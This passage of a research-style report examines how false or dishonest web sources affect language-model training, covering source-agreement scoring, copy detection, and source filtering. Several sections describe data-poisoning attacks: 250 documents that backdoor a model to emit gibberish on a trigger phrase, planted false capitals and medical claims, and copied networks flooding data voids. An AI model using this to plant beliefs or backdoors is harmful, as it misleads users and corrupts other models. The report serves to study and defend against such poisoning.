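A site's rating is also different from the share of its claims that are false. "Unreliable" may mean that a site invents stories, or that it never corrects its mistakes. A trainer can test how well the ratings predict false claims by checking a random sample of claims from each rating class. The ratings are useful if 30% of the claims on low-rated sites are false, compared with 3% on high-rated sites, but they add very little if the figures are 6% and 4%.

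### Scoring sources by agreement

When nobody has checked the claims, it may still be possible to judge sources by how much they agree with one another. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed such a method for patient records, where several observers may disagree and the true answer is unknown. It alternates between estimating which answers are true and how often each observer is wrong.

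Applied to a corpus, the observers are sources and the items are claims. Let *z* be the true status of claim *i* (true or false), and let *y* be what source *j* says about it. The model has two sets of unknowns: *π*, the proportion of claims in each category, and *θ*, the chance that source *j* gives answer *l* when the correct one is *k*. Given some estimate of these, the probability that the correct answer is *k* is

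$$P(z_i = k \mid y_i) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

Suppose half of all claims are true. A source that is right 90% of the time asserts a claim, and two sources that are each right 60% of the time deny it. The claim's chance of being true is proportional to 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and its chance of being false is proportional to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The claim is therefore 80% likely to be true, even though two of the three sources deny it.

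The method then uses these probabilities to update each source's error rates:

$$\theta_{j,k,l} = \frac{\sum_i P(z_i = k)\,[y_{ij} = l]}{\sum_i P(z_i = k)}$$

The bracket equals 1 if source *j* gave answer *l* and 0 otherwise, and the sums cover only the claims that source *j* addressed. The updated rates give new probabilities for the claims, and the process repeats until the numbers converge.

Agreement alone can't show whether sources are mostly honest or mostly lying. The model fits the data equally well if we swap "true" and "false" for every claim and treat every reliable source as unreliable. Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a guide to fitting the model with that statistical program, recommends a prior (an assumption about the error rates made before seeing the data) that favours observers who do better than chance. For a training corpus, this means assuming that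 most sources are right more often than wrong on the questions they answer.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* applied a similar idea to the web. Dong and colleagues used 16 extraction programs to collect 2.8 billion statements such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". The programs introduced far more errors than the pages contained, so the method also estimates whether each page contains the statements extracted from it.

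Each page *w* has an accuracy *A*, the chance that a fact it states is correct, and each question has one true answer and *n* possible false ones. The weight of a page's vote is

$$\text{vote}(w) = \ln\frac{nA_w}{1 - A_w}$$

If *U*(*v*) is the sum of the votes for answer *v*, the probability that *v* is the true answer is

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{U(v)}}{\sum_{v'} e^{U(v')}}$$

The page's accuracy is then the average probability of the answers it gives, weighted by *c*, the probability that the page really gives each one:

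$$A_w = \frac{\sum_v c_{wv}\,P(v)}{\sum_v c_{wv}}$$

In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American and two give it as Kenyan. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are 10 possible false answers, each vote is worth ln 15, or about 2.7. The totals are 10.8 and 5.4, which makes "American" 99.5% likely to be correct. The estimated accuracy of the two pages that give "Kenyan" then falls, so their votes count for less on other questions.

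The researchers obtained scores for about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They examined 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. For most of the other 15, the sampled facts were trivial, such as the fact that the films on a Hindi film site were in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominently other pages link to a site, so the method found accurate sites that a popularity ranking would have missed.

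It is less clear how well the method finds dishonest sites. All 15 gossip sites that the researchers looked up scored in the bottom half, but 52% of all websites scored above 0.8, so a site in the bottom half could still have scored above 0.8. The method also depends on facts with a fixed form and a single right answer. A propaganda site can invent a massacre but get every birthday and capital city right, and its score may barely drop.

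### When sources copy one another

Agreement is evidence of truth only if sources make their mistakes independently. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states this assumption for the Dawid–Skene model: once we know the true answer, one observer's error doesn't help us predict another's. Sites that copy from each other violate it. If three more pages copy the Kenyan claim in the Obama example, "Kenya" has five votes against four, and its probability rises from 0.4% to about 94%. The next update raises the estimated accuracy of the pages that repeat the falsehood and lowers that of the pages that had it right. A network of 150 sites could do this on any question that few other sites address, as in a data void.

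Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, look for copying in the mistakes that sources share. Two accurate sources will often give the same true answer independently, but they are unlikely to choose the same false one. If sources 1 and 2 have accuracies *A*₁ and *A*₂, the chance that they independently give the same false answer is

$$\frac{(1 - A_1)(1 - A_2)}{n}$$

If source 2 copies a proportion *c* of its answers from source 1, the chance becomes

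$$(1 - A_1)\,c + \frac{(1 - A_1)(1 - A_2)}{n}(1 - c)$$

With both accuracies at 0.8, ten possible false answers and *c* = 0.8, the probability that two sources share a false answer is 0.004 if they are independent and about 0.161 if one copies the other, which is 40 times as high. Copying makes a shared true answer only 1.2 times as likely, so a shared true answer is barely evidence of copying.

Once the method detects a copier, it discounts that source's vote. With *c* = 0.8, a certain copier's vote counts for at most a fifth of its normal weight. The three copies of the Kenyan claim would together add at most 0.6 of a vote, and "USA" would again be about 98% likely.

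Dong and colleagues tested this on lists of authors for 1,263 computer science books, as given by 877 online bookshops, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. The most common answer was right for 71% of those books. Weighting shops by accuracy alone raised this to 79%, allowing for copying alone raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right for 58%, so popularity was a poor guide here too.

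Spotting shared mistakes requires some idea of which answers are mistakes. If a falsehood is copied so often that it wins the first vote, the method treats it as true, and the copiers appear to share an accurate answer. The bookshop method therefore checks for copying from the first round, before it has chosen any answers. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points to further difficulties, such as chains of copying and several sites copying from one unseen original. A source may also contradict another on purpose, which cancels the other's vote. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) suggests that this is especially likely in contentious fields such as politics.

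Checking every pair of sources for copying is also hard at web scale. The bookshops formed about 385,000 pairs, but 5.6 million websites form nearly 16 trillion. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong and colleagues left detecting copying across billions of web sources as an open problem. A trainer can reduce the work by treating sites that investigators have already linked to one network as a single source, but this doesn't help with undiscovered networks.

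Checked facts help because copying a claim doesn't change whether it checks out. The Google researchers also tried setting each source's initial accuracy from its record on facts in Freebase, a public database, instead of giving every source the same value. This cut the average squared error of their main model from 0.105 to 0.054, although they measured that error largely against Freebase too. Claims checked in an audit could be used the same way for a training corpus. If a checker has marked a claim as false, its 150 copies count against the sites that published them.

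## How much false text changes a model, and what kind

Auditing a corpus is worthwhile only if the bad sources change what a model learns. A few dishonest sources will have little effect in a large enough corpus if the harm depends on the share of text that is false, but they will do the same damage in a corpus of any size if it depends on the absolute amount. It also matters whether false statements that are consistent with one another do more harm than the same number of unrelated errors.

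### When a fixed number of documents is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a case in which an attack's success depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its prompt. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, so about twenty times as much clean text did not protect the largest model.

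The result was similar in finetuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. When the researchers added an unwanted behaviour to a partly trained model, further training on clean text did slowly weaken it. They did not test whether such behaviour survives the later stages that turn a base model into a chatbot.

The gibberish result does not show that 250 false pages are enough to teach a model whatever false claim they contain. The gibberish was a rare behaviour tied to one phrase. No true text contradicted it, and more clean text on other subjects did not train the model to continue that phrase differently. But a false claim about vaccines has to compete with true pages about vaccines, and a bigger collection will usually contain more of those.

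### False claims that compete with true ones

Suppose that *n* passages in the training text give a false answer to some question and *m* passages give the true one. A model that simply reproduces these frequencies will give the false answer a probability of

$$P(\text{false}) = \frac{n}{n + m}$$

The total size of the collection affects the result of this formula only through *m*, because a larger collection normally has more true passages on the same question. The table gives the result for 250 false passages in one collection and in another with 20 times as much true text.

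| What the 250 false passages are about | True passages at first | Probability of the false answer | With 20 times as much true text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phrase that appears nowhere else | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A topic that few sources cover | 50 | 83% | 20% |
| A topic that many sources cover | 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

On this simple account, the importance of share and the importance of amount can be partly reconciled. The effect of false text depends on its share of the text on a particular question, and a fixed number of documents is enough only where almost nobody else has written about that question. A small group of liars can therefore have an effect most easily in a data void.

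In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested how a model's answers change with the share of false text in training. They continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-established facts, such as which animal runs fastest. The text imitated encyclopedia entries, news, forum posts and other styles. Each passage gave either the correct answer or a plausible wrong one (a tiger instead of a cheetah). The wrong passages made up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the total.

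With 10% false text, the models gave the planted wrong answer 5–9% of the time. This rose to 27–33% at 50% false text and to above 55% at 90% and 100%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. (The paper's abstract gives 55% for the whole range from 50% up, which its results do not support.) Typically, another 25–35% of answers matched neither option. If we assume that share was 30% throughout and exclude those answers, about 10% of the remaining answers were wrong at 10% false text and about 43% at 50%, which is close to what the formula predicts.

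These percentages are shares of the text about the 52 facts, since the added training text contained nothing else, so they don't mean that a corpus with 10% false pages would make a model wrong 5–9% of the time. A corpus that is 10% false overall could have almost no errors about the speed of cheetahs while nearly all its text about some obscure medicine is wrong.

The models had already seen these facts in pretraining, but that gave them little protection. Churina and colleagues found larger shifts on concrete, widely known facts than on specialised ones. The shifts also tended to come suddenly, after long stretches in which the preferred answer hardly changed. So a trainer who tests a model early in an update and finds no change can't assume that more of the same text will be harmless.

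Correct answers also fell when the models were asked the same questions in Russian, though they gave an unclear answer more often than the planted one.

Other evidence links what a model learns to how often it sees each answer. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that models recall a fact more reliably the more often it appears in pretraining text. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes models finetuned on two conflicting answers to the same question. GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and three other models split theirs just as evenly. When a question had only one trained answer, the models gave it a probability between 0.60 and 0.66.

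The absolute amount of false text still matters, because a model needs repeated exposure to learn a claim. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 500 statements per country, two small models favoured the false capital in 18 of 33 cases. After 1,000, both favoured it every time. For finetuning on machine-written documents that present a false claim as true, *Believe It or Not* (2025) puts the usual requirement at 2,000 to 10,000 documents, with less plausible claims needing more. However, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports little gain beyond 100 documents per claim.

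The formula can also fail in the other direction. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports a finetuning case in which adding clean examples of the same kind strengthened the effect of a fixed set of bad ones.

### A tiny share of medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training text, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025). Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. The review gives no starting rate, so it is hard to tell how large that increase is.

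This resembles the gibberish result, except that false medical claims have true ones to compete with. The likely explanation is that 0.001% of a whole dataset can be a large share of its text on one subject. In a collection of 100 billion words, it comes to a million words, or 2,000 pages of 500 words each. Those pages would have little effect if they were spread over all of medicine, but they could outnumber the accurate pages on a few treatments that other sources rarely discuss. Artsi and colleagues add that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources, so someone could plant false claims about them without access to a medical journal.

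The unchanged benchmark scores could lead a trainer to conclude that the false text had no effect. Similarly, when Churina and colleagues tested models trained on false text about 52 facts, most of their comparisons on TruthfulQA showed no significant change, although the models now gave wrong answers about those facts. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so it is unlikely to include questions about facts like theirs, such as those about cheetahs.

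### General damage

False text might also make a model worse overall, apart from any particular belief. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text at random and compared each model with one trained on clean text in otherwise identical conditions. They measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On clean test text, the damage roughly followed

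$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

where *ε* is the corrupted share and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. The exponent *a* determines how much a trainer gains by removing bad text. If it is 2, halving the corrupted share removes three-quarters of the damage, and a very small share does almost none. If it is 1, halving the share removes half.

Halder and colleagues prove that *a* should generally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the corrupted share and the clean model has reached a well-defined optimum. But their fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and training length. To explain this, they built a simplified model in which a few rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. A number *q* describes how quickly examples become rarer as they get more extreme. The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when the amount of data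 grows in step with the number of parameters, and 2 − 2/*q* when data is far more plentiful. For *q* = 3, the exponents are 0.6 and about 1.33, so halving the corrupted share would remove about 34% of the damage in the first case and 60% in the second.

These results involve much larger shares of corrupted text than the gibberish experiments, and random corruption differs from plausible lies. They still give a reason to expect a model's general quality to depend on the share of corrupted text, even where a rare behaviour depends on the number of corrupted examples.

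### Wrong answers and wrong decisions

The measured harm also depends on how the model has to use the false fact. Tian and Rizoiu used a game in which a fixed program tries to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. The program asks the model seven true-or-false questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The model never sees all eight cards at once, and its training data contains no text from the game.

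After receiving 1,000 false statements per country, eight models chose the false capital over the true one in 95.8–100% of direct comparisons. In the game, the false capital won 2.7–21.3% of the time, only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than with models that had received the same number of true statements.

The false training did more damage than those increases show, because it also led to more picks of other wrong cards. Gemma-2-9B picked the right capital 88.1% of the time after training on true statements and 61.7% after training on false ones, but the planted capital accounted for only 10.3 points of the 26.4-point drop. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match may be a third city.

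Correct direct answers did not guarantee correct decisions either. After 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still favoured the true capital for some countries when asked directly, but those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its choice changed from the true capital to the false one.

### One false rule or many unrelated errors

In the work discussed so far, the false statements mostly agreed with one another. Krestnikov's mathematics experiments test whether this agreement matters by changing the pattern of the errors while keeping their number fixed.

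A program wrote the 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with a correct and a wrong worked solution. For example, 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* simplifies to 2*x* + 15. For scattered errors, the program made a random mistake somewhere in the working, which might give 2*x* + 11. For coherent errors, it applied the same false rule to every problem of a type, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, which gives 2*x* + 5 in this example.

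After training, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the program could have produced for a problem, about 12 on average for scattered errors, and calculated how much of the total probability went to the right one:

$$s = \frac{p_0}{p_0 + p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k}$$

Here *p*₀ is the probability that the model gives the right solution, and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the probabilities of the *k* possible wrong ones. A model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50%, however many forms the error could take. A score above 50% means training favoured the right answer by more than its frequency.

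| Parameters | Scattered errors | One false rule | One false rule, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

Small models score low in the second column because they spread probability over wrong solutions that never appeared in training, each of which counts against the right one, and not because they favour falsehood. On a related set of problems with no wrong solutions, where the score should have been 100%, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored 64.1% and one with 86 million scored 99.7%. The scores for the false rule fall slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability.

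In a second set of problems, each text was either right or wrong rather than paired with its opposite. At 86 million parameters, the right answer scored 59.4% against scattered errors and 50.1% against a false rule. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, it scored 54.5–56.8% against scattered errors and 49.3–50.7% against a single rule. The roughly sevenfold increase in size over that range did not help the models reject the consistent falsehood.

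### Why comparing answers in pairs exaggerated the effect

Researchers more often test this by checking whether a model gives a correct answer more probability than one particular wrong answer. The 86-million-parameter model did so in 87.4% of pairs with scattered errors, which seems like a strong preference for truth.

Most of that comes from the counting. Suppose half the training solutions are wrong, and a wrong solution can take ten forms that the model can't predict. If the model reproduces frequencies, it gives 50% to the right solution and 5% to each wrong one. It then rates the right solution as more probable in every pair, even though it gives right and wrong solutions equal probability overall.

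Krestnikov confirmed this with false rules drawn at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the success rate in pairs from 47% to 79% but barely changed the right answer's share, which went from 47.9% to 47.8%. In the main experiment, the right answer was 37.4 points above chance in the pair test and 9 points above in the full count, so the pair test overstated the preference about fourfold.

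The splitting still helps someone who wants true answers. A model that always writes the most probable continuation at each step can give the right solution even when the wrong ones have more probability in total. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems this way after training with scattered errors, compared with 35.5% after training with the false rules. The gap was at least ten percentage points at every size, including sizes where the full count showed no preference for the right answer.

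### Errors that follow a pattern

False text can be consistent without repeating one statement. Krestnikov built a version in which each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was off by one of ten amounts, determined by a digit in the problem. The errors looked varied, but a model could learn the pattern. In models with 418 million parameters or more, the right answer's share fell to 43.1–44.7%, about 11 points lower than when the errors had no learnable pattern. When the amount depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share returned to roughly 50%.

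That drop below 50% may just reflect lower confidence in the arithmetic rather than a shift towards the false system, particularly as the two conditions used different problems. The right answer was still more probable than the specific wrong answer from the training text. In one group of models, it got 65.1% of the probability shared between the two.

The finding that consistent errors escape correction had one exception. When the false rule added the same fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, the right answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, though the correct steps that followed may have helped the right answer. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine what a model absorbs.

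More complicated rules did no worse. With 4, 16 or 64 stored amounts instead of one, the right answer's share at 86 million parameters stayed between 51.3% and 52.6%. This is evidence against the idea that motivated the experiments, that training favours truth because truth is simpler to describe.

### When errors outnumber right answers

Krestnikov also trained 86-million-parameter models on text with two or four scattered errors for every correct solution.

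| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share expected from frequency | Measured share of the right answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | +6.3 points |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | +11.6 points |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | +16.1 points |

The right answer's probability fell as the number of errors per correct solution rose, but less than frequency alone would predict. With four errors per correct solution, the wrong answers together held 63.9% of the probability. An even split would give each about 16%, less than half the right answer's share. The growing difference in the last column is less certain, because among solutions of equal length it was 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 points, and each figure comes from only two training runs.

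A single false rule was much more damaging once most of the solutions followed it. When 60% of the solutions followed the rule, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of problems. This rose to 85% of problems when 70% of the solutions followed the rule, and to 90% when 80% did. These tests compared answers in pairs, which is fair here because each problem had only one false answer. They used the smallest model, so the figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

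### Consistent stories in ordinary text

Listing every wrong answer is possible in mathematics but rarely practical in ordinary prose. Krestnikov tried a version of the experiment with 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on. After training on equal amounts of original and altered text, models gave the original paragraph more probability in 45.9–48.7% of pairs, showing no preference for the true version. Random replacements allowed too many false versions for a fair comparison, so this test can't show whether scattered errors in prose do less harm than consistent ones.

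Real misinformation usually contains a story as well as details, and the story may outlast the details. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, of whom 24 faced charges over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages containing the false claim, which made up 1.76% of the training text. They trained other copies on corrected passages or neutral text, then asked all the models to write summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

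The copies trained on false posts reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected passages and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The models often mentioned the arrests without giving the number 183. Models trained on the misleading wording with the correct figure of 24 also wrote about arrests, so correcting the number alone would not have corrected the account. The exact rate is uncertain because the three copies trained on false posts varied widely, with 2, 5 and 8 false reports out of 12.

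Consistent falsehoods may have less effect on a model when other text provides a way to check them. After Krestnikov added steps that checked one kind of calculation against another, the correct answer came out ahead in 60.5–70.9% of pairs, up from about half. These were only pair comparisons, so the counting problem described above could account for some of the gain.

### Prolific liars and repeated stories

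These results suggest that one prolific liar who repeats a consistent story is harder to average out than many people who make unrelated errors. Suppose 100 pages answer the same question and 40 are right. If the other 60 come from people who each make a different mistake, a model that reproduces frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each wrong answer 1%. If a single network instead publishes the same false answer on all 60 pages, that answer gets 60% and becomes the most probable one.

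This inference rests on small models and mostly on mathematical text. The largest model in the mathematics experiments had about 3 billion parameters, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on a real web corpus, with its mix of sources that lie and sources that make honest mistakes. Current commercial models may also know enough about the world to reject a consistent falsehood that a small model would absorb, although the 7-billion-parameter model that learned wrong answers about cheetahs and hockey pucks is some evidence against this.

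If the inference holds, how often a source is wrong is a poor guide to how much harm it does. A forum with 30,000 unrelated mistakes might affect a model less than a network with 3,000 copies of one false story on a subject that few other sources cover. A trainer would want to know how often each false claim appears in the corpus and how much true text contradicts it, as well as how often each source is wrong.

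Unrelated lies can still be harmful, however. Every problem in the mathematics experiments came with a right answer, but a liar can invent an event, such as a massacre, that honest sources have never heard of and so have no reason to deny. Ten such inventions may be unrelated, and each could still be the only account of its subject in the training text.

People can also repeat a falsehood consistently without lying. Teachers who sincerely repeat the learning-styles myth reinforce one another's error, just as copies of a propaganda story do.

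## Removing dishonest sources before training

Leaving out unreliable sources is the most direct way to act on an audit. However, Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that filtering for accuracy may become difficult once AI systems write most of the text on the web. Developers now routinely filter training text, but most filters select for clear or educational writing rather than for truth. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removed unreliable sources and then measured whether the model became more truthful, so the case for source filtering relies on arithmetic and related experiments.

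### Four kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a block list of web addresses. *CRED-1* (2026) merges two public lists into a single list of 2,672 websites. Looking up an address takes almost no computation, but the list covers only a tiny part of the web. One of the two original lists also includes satire and sites that are merely biased, so blocking everything on it removes some text that wasn't meant to deceive.

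Site ratings are scores, so the trainer can choose how strict a cutoff to set. But people have rated few sites, and language models are a poor substitute for human raters. *CrediBench* (2025) reports that the models' credibility scores were off by about 15% on average and by more than 70% in the worst case. Without web search, the models gave no rating for 20% to 40% of sites, almost always because they had too little information about them.

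*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual way to filter pages with a quality classifier. The trainer picks a small set of good texts, and a program learns to tell them from ordinary web pages. The program then scores every page by its resemblance to the good set, and the trainer keeps the top fraction. According to *MiniCPM4* (2025), classifiers built on language models generally perform well but need far more compute than simple word-based ones.

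Checking individual claims takes more resources than any other method. One program splits each document into single claims, another compares each claim with a trusted reference, and a third turns the claims that pass back into prose. The method needs a reliable reference on every subject, which is easier to find for the life of a president than for last week's news.

Trainers can save money by first running a filter that needs little computing power. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to find text about dangerous biology. About 92% of the documents passed a keyword check, and a small language model checked only the rest. That second step took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the final model.

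### What removal achieves in the example corpus

In the example corpus of a million claims from 1,000 sources, 40% of the claims in the 50 bad sources are false, compared with 2% elsewhere. Removing exactly those 50 leaves 19,000 false claims among 950,000, so the false rate falls from 3.9% to 2.0%. It also discards 5% of the text, including 30,000 true claims.

A realistic filter makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the bad sources and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It removes 40 bad sources and about 47 good ones, so 54% of the text it removes comes from honest sources. The false rate falls to 2.4%.

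The general formula is

$$f' = f \times \frac{s(1-c) + (1-s)(1-w)}{b(1-c) + (1-b)(1-w)}$$

Here *f* is the false rate before filtering and *f*′ the rate afterwards. The bad sources account for a share *b* of the text and a share *s* of the false claims. The filter catches a share *c* of the bad sources and wrongly flags a share *w* of the good ones.

The benefit depends heavily on *s*, which measures the skew. In the table, the starting false rate stays at 3.9%, but each row spreads the false claims more evenly across sources than the row before.

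| Share of false claims in the worst 50 sources | False rate after perfect removal | False rate after the imperfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 5% (no skew) | 3.9% | 3.9% |

In every row, the trainer loses 5% of the text with perfect removal and almost 9% with the classifier. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because they hold only if the classifier stays just as accurate when the bad sources become more like the good ones.

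Removing wrongly flagged sources discards good text for no benefit. If people check 50 claims from each of the 87 or so flagged sources, about 4,400 checks in all, they can restore nearly all of the good ones. The trainer then loses only 4% of the text, and the false rate is still 2.4%.

Filtering individual claims would work much better than filtering sources if it were equally accurate. A checker that caught 80% of the false claims and wrongly dropped 5% of the true ones would leave a false rate of about 0.8% and remove about 8% of the text. But it would have to evaluate a million claims, while a source filter has to evaluate only a thousand sources.

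Filtering can lower the average rate of falsehood without protecting the model in a data void, a topic that few reliable sources cover. If the filter misses even one network of dishonest sources there, the model can still learn the same falsehood as before.

### Finetuning on accurate text

Accurate training text doesn't guarantee an accurate model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares several ways of preparing finetuning text for three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. The models learned to write biographies, summarise the plots of books and films, and explain medical terms. The training text came from Wikipedia or from each model's own earlier answers.

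The researchers filtered this text in two ways. The external filter kept a claim if the matching Wikipedia article supported it. The internal filter used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a claim is true. The researchers treat this prediction as the model's belief. They kept the number of claims in each training example the same across these conditions so that length differences would not distort the comparison.

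They then asked each finetuned model about new subjects and counted the claims that the reference articles did not support. The table gives these hallucination rates for one model, Mistral 7B.

| Finetuning text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 86.4% | 65.4% |
| Human-written | 45.1% | 65.6% | 43.2% |
| Human-written, claims the model believes | 33.1% | 35.2% | 35.9% |
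| Model's own, random claims | 46.6% | 47.9% | 58.9% |
| Model's own, claims Wikipedia supports | 30.5% | 32.5% | 39.1% |
| Model's own, claims the model believes | 23.4% | 29.1% | 31.2% |

The text in the last row contained more errors than the text in the row above, yet it led to fewer hallucinations. The researchers suspect that unfamiliar facts, even correct ones, lead a model to make confident claims about things it hasn't learned. In line with this, the internal filter generally helped most on obscure subjects.

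However, much of the improvement came from making fewer claims and refusing more requests. Before finetuning, Mistral made about 63 claims per biography and refused 1% of requests. After training on its own believed claims, it made about 10 and refused 29%. These averages imply that supported claims per biography fell from roughly 19 to 8. Training on claims chosen at random, regardless of truth, achieved about half of the drop in the hallucination rate for biographies.

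This experiment doesn't test source filtering directly, since the human-written text came from Wikipedia and included no sources known to lie. But it suggests that a trainer could remove every falsehood from the finetuning text and still end up with a model that makes things up. Filtering by belief is also weak when the model already believes a myth. If it learned in pretraining that broken mirrors bring bad luck, the probe may well let that claim through.

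### Filtering pretraining text

The best evidence that filtering can keep specific content out of a model comes from O'Brien and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents that contained terms linked to biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions that did not list the possible answers, but their general abilities did not noticeably decline. Another 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology largely failed to restore the missing knowledge.

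Filtering out lies is harder than filtering out a topic. Documents about dangerous viruses share a vocabulary, so a keyword filter can discard all of them, true or false. The same filter can't separate false pages about vaccines from the true ones the trainer needs to keep, because both use the same words. A record of which sites publish false claims might separate them.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering would not stop a chatbot from repeating a Pravda article it finds through a web search.

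O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite biology papers with errors, then mixed the false papers into the last stage of pretraining. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and finetuning the filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores on the real biology. The researchers suspect that errors invented separately for each document did not teach the models a coherent false belief. That would fit Krestnikov's finding that scattered errors do less damage than a consistent rule.

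In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question whether pretraining text needs filtering at all. They compared a sample of raw web text with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of the text. Small models did better on most of the filtered versions, but larger models that trained for long enough predicted new text best after training on the raw sample. The researchers estimate that for a collection of 240 trillion tokens, reaching the point where raw text works best would take about 10³⁰ calculations, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest training run they cite.

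Their main measure was how well a model predicts text, which can improve even as the model repeats more myths. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to do more harm than meaningless junk, but argue that false statements are rare. For exam questions in four subjects, they searched web text for matching documents and had a language model judge whether each one supported or refuted the correct answer. In medical genetics, they found an average of 2.80 supporting documents and 0.23 refuting ones. The ratio of supporting to refuting documents was higher in the other three subjects. But exam questions mostly concern settled facts, and a search for pages about learning styles could give very different results.

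*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how training on a filtered corpus affects truthfulness. The researchers continued pretraining a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on SlimPajama, a collection strictly filtered for quality and safety. The model's average score on seven factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 44.0. Nearly all of that gain came from one summarisation test, and the two TruthfulQA scores fell slightly. The experiment had no comparison model trained for the same time on less filtered text, and SlimPajama's filters do not target unreliable sources.

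The same researchers got a much larger gain from judging the model's own writing during pretraining. The model wrote 16 continuations of each passage, a stronger model scored them for accuracy and quality, and training favoured the highest-scoring ones. The factuality average rose to 57.6, and both TruthfulQA scores improved. However, the stronger model was told to treat the original human text as accurate. If that text was a lie, a truthful continuation could score lower for contradicting it, so this method may still depend on good sources.

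### Recognising a falsehood

One objection to filtering is that a model that has never seen a falsehood may not recognise one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found something similar with toxic language. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, plus enough text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts, to make up between 0% and 25% of the total.

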